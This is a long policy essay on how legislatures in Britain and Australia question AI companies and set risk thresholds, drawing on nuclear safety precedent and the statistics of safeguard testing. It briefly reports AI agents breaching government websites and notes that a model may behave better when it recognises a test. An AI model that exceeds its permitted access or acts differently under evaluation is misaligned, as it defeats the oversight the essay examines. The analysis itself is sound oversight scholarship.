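The companies did offer some evidence of that kind. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. This is a real example of a developer holding back a product, but it doesn't show how far short the model fell, or whether OpenAI would do the same if a competitor were a month ahead. The members would have needed the test results and somebody to explain them.

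Booth-Smith said, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe," a careful wording that left out models Anthropic uses only internally. He also said that Anthropic's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that models might cause real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. A company has little to gain from exaggerating the weapons risk to a parliamentary committee, although warnings about a product's power can also advertise it.

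The members also obtained something close to a promise when they asked what the companies would do if British intelligence agencies or AISI warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and, if it controlled the model, could halt deployment or training, or decide against release. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. Both added that their companies do not always control a model that another company hosts, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

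Under that arrangement, Anthropic decides what counts as convincing. If Anthropic disagreed with AISI about a dangerous model, the committee could recall Booth-Smith and question him about his earlier statements, but nobody could force Anthropic to withdraw the model.

A week earlier, on 5 October, the New York City Council had sought a firmer commitment from the same four companies, this time under oath. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). An oath makes lying riskier, but a witness can still leave a question unanswered, as Dwyer did by referring to OpenAI's own judgement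 rather than to failed tests.

Alice Friend of Google gave the council a more informative reply, saying that there was not yet a rigorous enough scientific basis for putting precise probabilities on some catastrophic risks. Legislators who hear this know they can't wait for exact probabilities from a company before deciding what to do.

#### AISI and the officials

De Zoete told the British committee that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one that AISI considered dangerous. He said that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, Infobae reports.

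None of this was secret, but it is useful to have it from AISI's director. If a company mentions that AISI tested its new model, customers may mistake that for approval. After 13 October, anyone can respond by citing the director's own account of what testing means.

By then, according to Infobae, AISI had moved from the science department that set it up to the Cabinet Office. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. Byrne said afterwards that officials had also admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

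The timetable listed no minister. Officials can explain current arrangements, but by convention they don't defend political choices or make new ones, so the committee could establish that Britain had no compulsory rules but couldn't get a proper answer about why. MPs had a better chance of getting one on 30 November, when the Prime Minister appeared before the Liaison Committee. He read them passages from AISI's letter to him, including its view that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which AISI called highly uncertain. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI.

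### The Australian inquiry

Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI on 6 October, less than two weeks after the Prime Minister revealed that the company's agents had breached several government websites. Sam Altman declined to appear. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

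Altman's absence probably reduced public attention to the hearing more than it limited what the members learned. Kwon is senior enough to speak for the company, and he made specific commitments. He said OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, review its agents' testing back to November 2025, monitor the training of new models more closely, and support compulsory reporting of breaches. Most of these are commitments a committee can check later. But Altman has the final say over how much risk OpenAI takes to stay ahead of its competitors, and the members could not make him explain it, because Australia's Parliament can only use its power to jail people for contempt, for up to six months, against those it can reach.

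Kwon read reporters a statement outside the hearing and took no questions, so only the committee members could press him that day. They did not spend all their time doing so. Near the end, opposition MP Andrew Hastie gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers of AI's benefits, and Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites by its models, and that it would have reported any breach within days. The committee had no independent way to check the finding, but the statement about reporting was a useful standard to have on record, for Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

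An earlier Australian committee got much less from the industry. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported that a 2024 Senate inquiry complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions" by large technology companies. A plausible explanation for the change is that by October 2026 OpenAI had to account for an embarrassing incident and faced a government that was considering new rules.

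On 12 October, soon after the hearing, the joint committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to the Prime Minister recommending independent safety audits of leading AI companies. Experts would have access to the companies' systems, and the government would receive reports of risks and incidents. Developers that train frontier models in Australia would also have to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

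On 10 November the government announced that frontier developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the government said these measures matched the committee's early advice. The announcement came only four weeks after the committee's letter, but the government had already said it wanted to introduce legislation on frontier models by the end of the year, so the letter may have shaped a plan that was coming anyway. Both main parties had signed the letter, which probably made the plan safer to announce.

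The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed around the end of November with 46 recommendations and clarified some of what the letter left vague. Evaluators would work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. A developer that trains its models overseas might meet the requirement through the international network of government AI institutes, so it would not have to repeat the process in every country.

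The members also had to choose between learning about incidents and punishing them. They recommended that regulators be barred from penalising a company using information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. Companies will report more if reporting is safer, but some people will see a developer escape punishment for an incident it has admitted.

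The report also calls for a standing parliamentary committee on AI, which would outlast this inquiry. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* from an earlier inquiry had already proposed a permanent joint committee on AI and emerging technologies.

### Time, expertise and party

A committee can investigate thoroughly if it has enough time and documents, as the House committee that examined the Boeing 737 MAX did. It can't be as thorough in an afternoon of questioning a policy director, because an evasive witness can stall until the next member's turn.

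The British committee has tried to address this by keeping its new inquiry open indefinitely. It plans to use letters, visits and short reports as well as hearings, track what companies and ministers promise, and return to questions they leave unanswered. Letters may suit AI better than hearings. If a member asks Larkfield's representative at a hearing how long the company's safeguards survived testing, the representative may reply that she will write to the committee. In a letter, the committee can demand the number, the date and the version of the model.

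A committee also needs people who can understand the answers it gets. Most of the staff of British select committees are generalists, although committees can hire specialist advisers. Congress had its own scientific advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995, and it now gets some of that help from the Government Accountability Office. These arrangements don't give a committee its own team to test frontier models, so members must rely on findings from AISI, METR or the companies, and may misread those findings.

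Parliamentary committees have no fixed method for weighing evidence. Unlike an auditor, who can set a pass mark in advance, a committee hears the witnesses it invites and then agrees on a text. For example, several British regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that their main difficulty was a shortage of resources rather than of legal powers, but its September report stressed the powers they lacked. The committee may well have been right, since a regulator can ask for more staff to do its present job without noticing what a new job would require. But because committee members have no set test to apply, they have to explain such a choice.

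Party loyalty has been less of an obstacle in these inquiries than one might expect. Byrne criticised a government of his own party, the Australian letter had signatures from both sides, and Hawley opened his investigation around the time a Republican president was dismissing fears about AI as "sick conspiracies". This may change once there is a bill to vote on, because a governing-party MP risks more by voting against her own government than by signing a critical report. National interest can also lead committees to ask gentler questions. Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest there, and the opposition has no obvious reason to want them to leave.

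Even a well-prepared and united committee can't order a company to do anything. It could not have delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and can't give AISI access to a model. Such changes have to come from the company, a regulator with the power to impose them, or the government and Parliament through a new law.

### How often governments accept recommendations

The political scientists Meghan Benton and Meg Russell made the best-known attempt to measure the influence of British select committees, studying seven House of Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. They graded recommendations by the size of the change called for, compared them with the government's written replies, and traced what ministers later did. They also interviewed people who had worked for the committees and in government.

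The government accepted about 40% of the recommendations, and a similar share eventually took effect. Recommendations for small changes were the most likely to succeed, but around a third of those for significant policy changes did too. This is a better record than one would expect of a body that can only advise.

Neither figure directly measures influence. Ministers sometimes accept a recommendation because they had already decided to do the same thing, and committees sometimes recommend measures they have heard the government is planning. The Australian government's November announcement has this problem. A different minister can also adopt a rejected recommendation years later, and may not mention where it came from.

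Benton and Russell thought that much of the committees' influence lay outside their recommendations. Inquiries gathered evidence in one place and drew attention to neglected subjects, and officials dropped weak plans because they dreaded defending them at a hearing. Abandoned plans are hard to count, so the evidence for this last effect comes mostly from interviews, and people who have spent years on a committee may overrate its effect.

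The study covered government departments, which deal regularly with the committees that examine them. A foreign company can ignore a committee more easily, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how often OpenAI or Meta will follow a committee's recommendations.

The record on AI is short and mixed. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. More than two years later, de Zoete and Little still described a system in which a developer may refuse.

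Australia's Senate committee published its final report in November 2024. The Senate expects a government reply within three months, but the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 16 months later, on 1 April 2026. OpenAI's agents breached the government websites in June, less than three months after that response. If British ministers keep to their two-month convention, they will answer the November 2026 report from Byrne's committee in January 2027.

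## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Liam Byrne's committee listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. The first was the lack of an official definition of which harms and risks are acceptable. In the meantime, developers use their own risk thresholds. Whoever sets a threshold also decides how much danger some people will bear for the benefit of others, though thresholds look like a matter for engineers because developers usually write them as descriptions of what a model can do.

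### What a threshold decides

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous models, OpenAI aimed to prevent "severe harm", which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reached the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's policy that year set a similar threshold of significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

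A biologist can run an experiment to find out how much a model helps novices, but she can't use her training to determine whether "severe" harm should begin at thousands of deaths or at 200, or how much extra danger is acceptable from a model that also helps people develop vaccines.

The people who benefit from a risk are often not the people it endangers. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of a dam. The dam endangers people who live nearby, while people further away share the benefits. Similarly, software companies pay for Larkfield's model because it finds flaws in their products, but hospital patients who have never heard of Larkfield may suffer if an attacker gets hold of the model. A stricter threshold would protect those patients from attackers, but it would also delay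 hospitals that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software.

### Thresholds set by companies and standards bodies

Companies sometimes act on their own thresholds even when it is to their own disadvantage. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to the Associated Press story *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, published by WSOC-TV. The companies also know their models best, and their thresholds are more specific than anything British ministers have published.

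Each company chooses the threshold, judges whether its model has reached it, and can rewrite it. LBC reported that OpenAI told MPs Astra "didn't refuse enough", but the standard for "enough" was OpenAI's own. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to make it only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such a clause is understandable, since a company that holds back alone could lose customers without making anyone safer. But it also means the least careful developer can influence how much risk the others accept.

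A threshold may also determine whether anyone outside the company checks the model. Before its October hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested asking whether companies should decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). If Larkfield wrongly decides that its model falls below the threshold, no one runs the test that would have revealed the mistake.

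Standards bodies, whose committees include many industry experts, mostly avoid choosing the acceptable level of risk. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four grades of reliability. A system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times at the lowest grade, and between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times at the highest. The grades give engineers a common scale, but the grade a chemical plant needs depends on how much risk is tolerable there. The international guide for people who write safety standards defines tolerable risk based on the current values of society.

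The main management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has no such scale of failure rates. Organisations that follow it set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer could earn a certificate for managing risk in an orderly way while accepting far too much of it.

AISI may soon propose something more definite. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Prime Minister's four "guardrails" contain no numbers. He wants humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks, independent experts to check them, and AI to serve good purposes. If AISI turns these aims into pass marks, ministers will need to adopt the pass marks as their own policy. Otherwise AISI, which says it doesn't approve or reject models, will in effect have decided which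 ones are acceptable.

### The committee's answer

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that decisions about which risks to accept and which safeguards to require "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Research and academic institutions would inform those decisions, and MPs would not have to write the risk thresholds themselves.

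The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee thinks firms, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, what evidence they use, how to challenge a limit, and who acts when a developer exceeds one.

Ministers have not yet taken on the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable. In January 2026, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan answered a question about whether the government had a threshold of dangerous capability that would trigger action, but he named none. He said that four other departments (the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence) shared responsibility for weapons risks, including defining thresholds, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers may have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons threshold secret, but Narayan did not say whether any of the four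 departments had set one.

Tech Monitor reported that, under the previous government, a Commons committee wanted ministers to explain what would make them decide to legislate, including which measures of a model's performance or training they would consider.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to settle more of this question in legislation. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wants heavier duties for higher-risk systems and a complete ban on some uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details. A ban sets the acceptable risk at zero, which suits a use that almost nobody wants to defend. It would be a poor way to deal with Larkfield's model, because the people who repair software flaws and the people who exploit them both need to find them first.

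### The case for elected decision-makers

The argument for the committee's position has three premises:

1. A risk threshold contains a value judgement about how much harm to accept, who should bear it and for what benefit.
2. Anyone who makes that judgement on behalf of a whole country needs democratic authority.
3. Ministers or legislators can state the judgement clearly enough for engineers and auditors to use it.

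Risk thresholds contain value judgements. HSE pointed out that people seem more willing to tolerate the risk of electrocution at home, which then killed about 40 people a year in Britain, than that of something more insidious, such as poisoning. Two hazards with the same chance of killing someone can therefore matter differently to the people exposed to them. HSE saw nothing unusual in disliking one hazard more than another, though an expert might call this irrational. According to Brightmine's *R2P2*, a summary of HSE's later approach, people may reject even a high-quality risk assessment if they don't share the values behind it.

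Some AI thresholds may seem purely technical because almost everyone shares the value judgement behind them. Almost nobody wants a model to give a novice everything he needs to start a pandemic, for example. But if a model makes him slightly more likely to succeed and also saves thousands of researchers a month's work each, somebody still has to weigh the added risk against the benefit to research.

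Democratic authority is needed because people can't choose these risks individually. A patient can't opt out of the risk that someone will attack her hospital the way a climber can decide against a dangerous mountain. HSE thought society could settle such matters only as it settles other large transfers of costs and benefits, through public discussion, representative institutions and the law. Voters can't remove OpenAI's board if it chooses badly.

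Under this premise, a government has authority over the risks it allows its own people to run, but much less over what happens elsewhere. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and that developers have little control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after release. British ministers can state how much risk they find acceptable and still have no way to hold a foreign model to that limit.

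#### The objection from expertise

Ministers may misunderstand the evidence or give in to public panic. HSE faced similar doubts about explaining nuclear risks to the public. Many experts thought the numbers were too uncertain and difficult for most people, or that most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE published an accurate account anyway, because people were already worried and had a right to good technical advice about the risks they bore.

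Ministers don't need to estimate the risk themselves. They can ask AISI how likely a model is to help an attacker, then decide whether that likelihood is too high. In April 2026, Narayan described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions, and Parallel Parliament records him saying that it had tested more than 30 models. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends involving the public alongside the technical analysis, to learn what worries people and why.

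The harder problem is that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). A minister who sets a threshold must therefore decide which experts to believe as well as how much risk to accept. Giving the decision to an expert panel would not avoid this, since somebody would have to choose the panel. One advantage of leaving it to a minister is that the minister has to defend the choice in Parliament.

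### Britain's limits for nuclear power

Britain's nuclear regulator has already turned public judgements about risk into limits that engineers can use. The limits began with an inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, said in his 1986 report that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. According to HSE, he also noticed that the electricity company's safety criteria differed from the nuclear inspectors', and wanted both re-examined to remove avoidable inconsistencies.

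HSE published its document in February 1988, invited comments, and published the comments that November. A second public inquiry, into a power station at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

HSE distinguished a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust somebody to control it, and expect further reductions where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to take it more or less as it is. HSE's limits apply to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

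| Annual chance of death | How HSE used it | A comparable risk at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that a worker should bear | Work in high-risk groups within industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that a member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Traffic accidents |
| 1 in 100,000 | Most that a member of the public should bear from a new nuclear station | Accidents at work in the safest parts of industry |
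| 1 in 1,000,000 | Level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | Gas fire or explosion at home |

The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported the two limits for the public when HSE released the document. HSE compared nuclear risks with risks that people already ran, then set the limits by judgment rather than by formula.

A plant whose risk is above the limit can't normally operate, even if complying would put its owner out of business. Below the limit, the owner must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The closer the risk is to the limit, the more the owner has to spend. Once the risk falls into the broadly acceptable region, the regulator need not require further reductions. An engineer can design to these rules, and an inspector can check her calculations.

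Parliament left the numbers to regulators. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required employers to reduce risks so far as reasonably practicable. When an MP asked the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, what he would do about the new document, he replied that the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, would consider the comments before forming its own view (Hansard, 1988). Ministers answered in Parliament for nuclear safety, and a minister could direct HSE in a specific matter. The nuclear case is good evidence that public institutions can produce usable limits, but appointed officials did most of the work. They published their reasoning and revised it after public comment and a second inquiry.

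HSE later extended the approach to other industries. Its consultation drew more than 150 responses, and HSE reported in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that nobody had identified an area where the proposed criteria would create difficulties. Some engineers have since been less happy with the results. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes how companies use such targets. One way to misuse a limit on a person's total risk is to apply it separately to each possible accident, because ten accidents that each fall just below the limit add up to nearly ten times the permitted risk.

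The numbers used for nuclear risk would be hard to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they can calculate the danger to someone who lives a mile from the plant. With an AI model, there is no equivalent person whose danger can be calculated, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

An annual risk to one person is also a poor measure of a rare catastrophe. HSE treated "societal risk" separately because a disaster such as Chernobyl disrupts a whole society as well as killing people. In 2001 it proposed that the annual chance of an industrial accident that might kill 50 or more people at once should be no more than 1 in 5,000.

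The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was also worried about software. A plant can guard against a faulty component by adding a backup of a different design, but HSE cited experiments in which programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. Two AI safety filters built by different teams might likewise miss the same attack.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose that Larkfield's regulator drops the 200-hour rule and instead limits how often the model may fail. The auditors try 300 times to get the repaired model to help attack a hospital, and the safeguards block every attempt. How often might the safeguards still fail?

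Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt gets through. The chance that the safeguards block a single attempt is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they block *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the auditors look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 tests the bound is about 1%.

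At that rate, a million attempts would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but 300 tests are too few to tell. A model that failed once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and 1 in a million would take about 3 million.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

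- **The tests are independent.** If the auditors merely reworded ten ideas 30 times each, they may have learned little more than they would from ten tests, for which the bound is about 26%.
- **The tests resemble real attempts.** Attackers share whatever works. If one of them finds a prompt that always gets through, the others can copy it, and the failure rate in real use may rise far above 1%.
- **The auditors notice every failure.** If they recognise only 80% of failures, the bound rises to about 1.25%.
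- **The system stays the same.** The result does not apply to a later version, or to a model that behaves better because it recognises a test. If Larkfield repairs the model after a failure, the auditors must start counting again with new tests.

The million also refers to attempts, which are only a fraction of all uses. If one use in 1,000 is an attempt to attack a hospital, a million uses include 1,000 attempts, and a 1% failure rate would let ten of them through.

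An auditor can report from this evidence that a named version of the model, with its safeguards on, blocked all 300 attempts, and that its failure rate on attempts of that kind is below 1% at 95% confidence. She should also list the assumptions. She can't conclude from the numbers that the model is safe enough to sell.

That decision depends on what a failure does. Most ministers would put up with 10,000 failures that each produced a rude reply, but they might not accept ten that each produced a working plan for shutting down a hospital. A minister would also want to know how useful the model is, and whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Even the 95% confidence level is a choice about how much doubt to accept. At 99%, the same 300 tests would give a bound of about 1.5%.

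### From a limit on harm to a number of tests

Ministers can set a limit on harm instead of choosing a failure rate directly. Suppose the technology minister decides that Larkfield's model should lead to no more than one successful attack on a hospital every ten years, on average. AISI estimates that people will try 5,000 times a year to get the model's help with such an attack, and that one in 20 of the attempts that get past the safeguards will end in a successful attack. The safeguards can then fail at most twice a year, or once in 2,500 attempts. By the rule of three, the auditors need about 7,500 tests without a failure.

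If AISI estimated instead that only one in 1,000 failures would end in a successful attack, the safeguards could fail 100 times a year, or in 2% of attempts, without exceeding the minister's limit, and 150 clean tests would be enough. The limit is the same in both cases, but the estimate changes the amount of testing by a factor of 50. Whoever supplies the estimate therefore strongly influences what the limit means in practice, which is a strong reason to publish the estimate and let other experts challenge it.

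#### The objection from vagueness

For some dangers, nobody can supply a credible estimate. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October that of AI's possible misuses he gave the most weight to its potential to transform biological weapons, although this had not yet happened, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). With no past attacks to count, any annual probability would be largely guesswork. Ministers might then use a phrase such as "no unacceptable risk" and leave auditors to decide what it means.

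A usable limit doesn't have to be a probability. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes HSE's categories of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk as applying whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. Where HSE couldn't measure a risk well, it could use written standards or design targets. For AI, a minister could forbid the open release of any model that helps novices complete a specified set of steps towards a biological weapon, and keep the list of steps secret. Auditors could test whether a model gives that help without knowing how many people will seek it. The minister would still be guessing how much the rule improves safety, but Parliament could ask why the minister chose that limit.

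#### The objection from speed

A threshold that takes Parliament two years to pass may be useless by the time it becomes law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a law on frontier AI should delegate technical details, including thresholds, because capabilities and safety practices change quickly.

This is a good argument about the details, but the acceptable amount of harm doesn't usually change with every new model. If ministers set the limit at one successful attack every ten years, a regulator can revise the tests, the estimates and the number of attempts without asking Parliament each time. HSE similarly kept its overall limits separate from the detailed principles its inspectors used to assess reactors, and it expected to develop the detailed approach as new designs appeared.

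Delegation becomes harder to defend when a new model creates a danger that ministers have never considered. But a regulator may have to choose a limit within days, and waiting for a minister could do more harm than setting the wrong limit. The regulator could set a temporary limit that expires after a few months unless a minister confirms it. A minister who confirmed the limit would then have to defend it in Parliament.

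## How audit findings reach a legislature

Legislators can question a minister about a risk limit only if they know how well developers meet it. Larkfield's auditors, for example, broke its safeguards and found that the company had made a false claim. They could send these findings directly to a select committee or publish them. They could also give them to the regulator or the minister, who would then decide what to tell parliament.

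Each route lets someone cut or delay the findings. An auditor who reports directly to the legislature can leave things out, but no minister can suppress her report once she has sent it. A minister who gets the report first can hold it until a busy news day, or pass on the conclusion without the figures. If the auditors publish the findings, nobody can withdraw them, but a company that controls the auditors' access may have bargained over the text beforehand.

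### From the National Audit Office to Parliament

Britain's public auditors have reported to the House of Commons since the nineteenth century. Under an Act of 1866, some of their reports went through the Treasury, but the auditor had to present a report himself if the Treasury missed its deadline. Today the Comptroller and Auditor General is an officer of the House and reports to it on his value-for-money examinations.

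Suppose an auditor examines a tutoring scheme for poorer pupils. Before publication, the auditor's staff show the responsible department a draft so that both sides can agree on the facts. Officials can then argue for gentler wording, but they can't stop the report.

After the auditor publishes a report, the Committee of Public Accounts (PAC), a cross-party committee of MPs chaired by an opposition member, often holds a hearing. The main witness is normally the department's accounting officer rather than a minister because the committee, like the auditor, does not judge the merits of the policy. The auditor's staff brief the members beforehand, and he attends the hearing himself, so the person who audited the figures is present if an official gets one wrong.

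The committee then publishes its own report, which might recommend that the department release attendance figures every month. The government replies in a document called a Treasury Minute, which gives a target date for each recommendation it accepts. The Treasury later publishes progress reports, and the committee can call the official back if the date passes and nothing has happened.

Half a year can easily pass between the auditor's report and the government's reply. That delay hardly matters for a tutoring scheme, but a frontier developer would probably have replaced the audited model by then.

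In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sends its reports directly to the committees that asked for them. The members who requested a report can delay its public release for up to 30 days. The audited agency then has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about the recommendations.

### What the follow-up figures count

The British government accepts roughly nine in ten of the PAC's recommendations, and the Treasury's progress reports show whether departments have carried them out. Four years after making a recommendation, the GAO checks whether the agency has carried it out. In recent years agencies had done so for about three-quarters of recommendations, somewhat short of the GAO's 80% target.

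The PAC's rate is far higher than the roughly 40% that Benton and Russell found for other Commons committees, but the committees ask for different things. The PAC avoids disputes about policy and asks for changes that few officials will refuse, such as better record-keeping. By the time it makes a recommendation, the department has already agreed to the facts behind it.

The figures also give every recommendation equal weight, so an agency that makes eight minor changes and ignores two vital ones scores 80%. An auditor who wants a high score can recommend what the agency already planned to do. The American figure is harder to inflate than the British one because the GAO's staff look for evidence before they close a recommendation, while British departments report their own progress.

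A recommendation may achieve nothing even if a department carries it out fully. The tutoring department could publish its attendance figures every month, as it promised, without the pupils doing any better at mathematics.

A similar score for AI audits would need a shorter interval than the GAO's four years, since a frontier developer may release a dozen or so models in that time.

### When a regulator receives the findings first

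A British banking case shows how much a regulator can lawfully withhold. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, appointed a consultancy, Promontory, to examine how the bank RBS had dealt with struggling small businesses. Promontory delivered its final report in September 2016. British law restricts the FCA from disclosing some of the confidential information it collects from firms, and in 2017 the FCA published summaries instead of the full report.

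The Commons Treasury Committee demanded the report, obtained it, and published it in February 2018 under the protection of parliamentary privilege. Some 17 months had passed since Promontory finished. The confidentiality rule has a sensible purpose, since banks tell a regulator more if they expect it to keep their secrets. But the FCA could hardly show that its summary was fair while the only people who could compare it with the original were inside the FCA and the bank. (The American board that inspects company auditors also keeps some of its criticisms confidential.)

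A regulator also can't pass on information it never receives. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's frontier AI law did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly and leaves out most of what happens during an evaluation.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

The AI Security Institute (AISI) works for ministers, and Parliament has mostly heard about its work from them. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, sent the chair of the Commons science committee a copy of the International AI Safety Report, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In another letter that year, Kyle promised to keep both Houses up to date on AISI's work, but he was free to choose what to send and when.

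Legislators can also write to ministers with questions. In a letter dated 4 September 2026 on the UK Parliament website, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the AI minister, among other things, what the Hugging Face attack implied for Britain's safety arrangements, what reporting rules covered such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. A minister can answer such questions without disclosing the advice behind the answers.

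In late November, Parliament saw some of the advice itself. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. In the passages LBC quoted, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could one day build more capable AI with no human involvement. They concluded with a warning that AI could outpace human control.

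They also described current safety techniques as having "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a second-hand account of a Politico report, adds that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun, and that several authorities and AI companies had warned that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds.

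The Prime Minister chose to release the AI Security Institute's four-page letter. 10 Downing Street says he asked the institute to publish it, and his office put it on the government's website at 15:24 on Monday 30 November, the day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee. The MPs questioning him had little time to study it. His office had already given reporters some of his planned remarks, which appeared in Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) before the hearing.

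Releasing the full text was useful because people who hear a letter read aloud can't always tell where the quotation stops. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed to AISI the statement that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", but an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV attributed the same words to Burnham. Members would want to question the testers about the statement if it was their technical judgement, but the Prime Minister if it might be his own interpretation.

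Burnham gave the committee no such way to check another claim, that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he said the reports came from public and private organisations but did not break the figure down. Without a breakdown, the committee could not tell whether attacks had risen or organisations had become quicker to blame AI.

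The letter went from AISI to the public in about a day, while the report on RBS took 17 months. It also reached someone who could act on it. Tom Ough, a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The letter's own effect is hard to judge because the attack had disrupted a large government department that same week.

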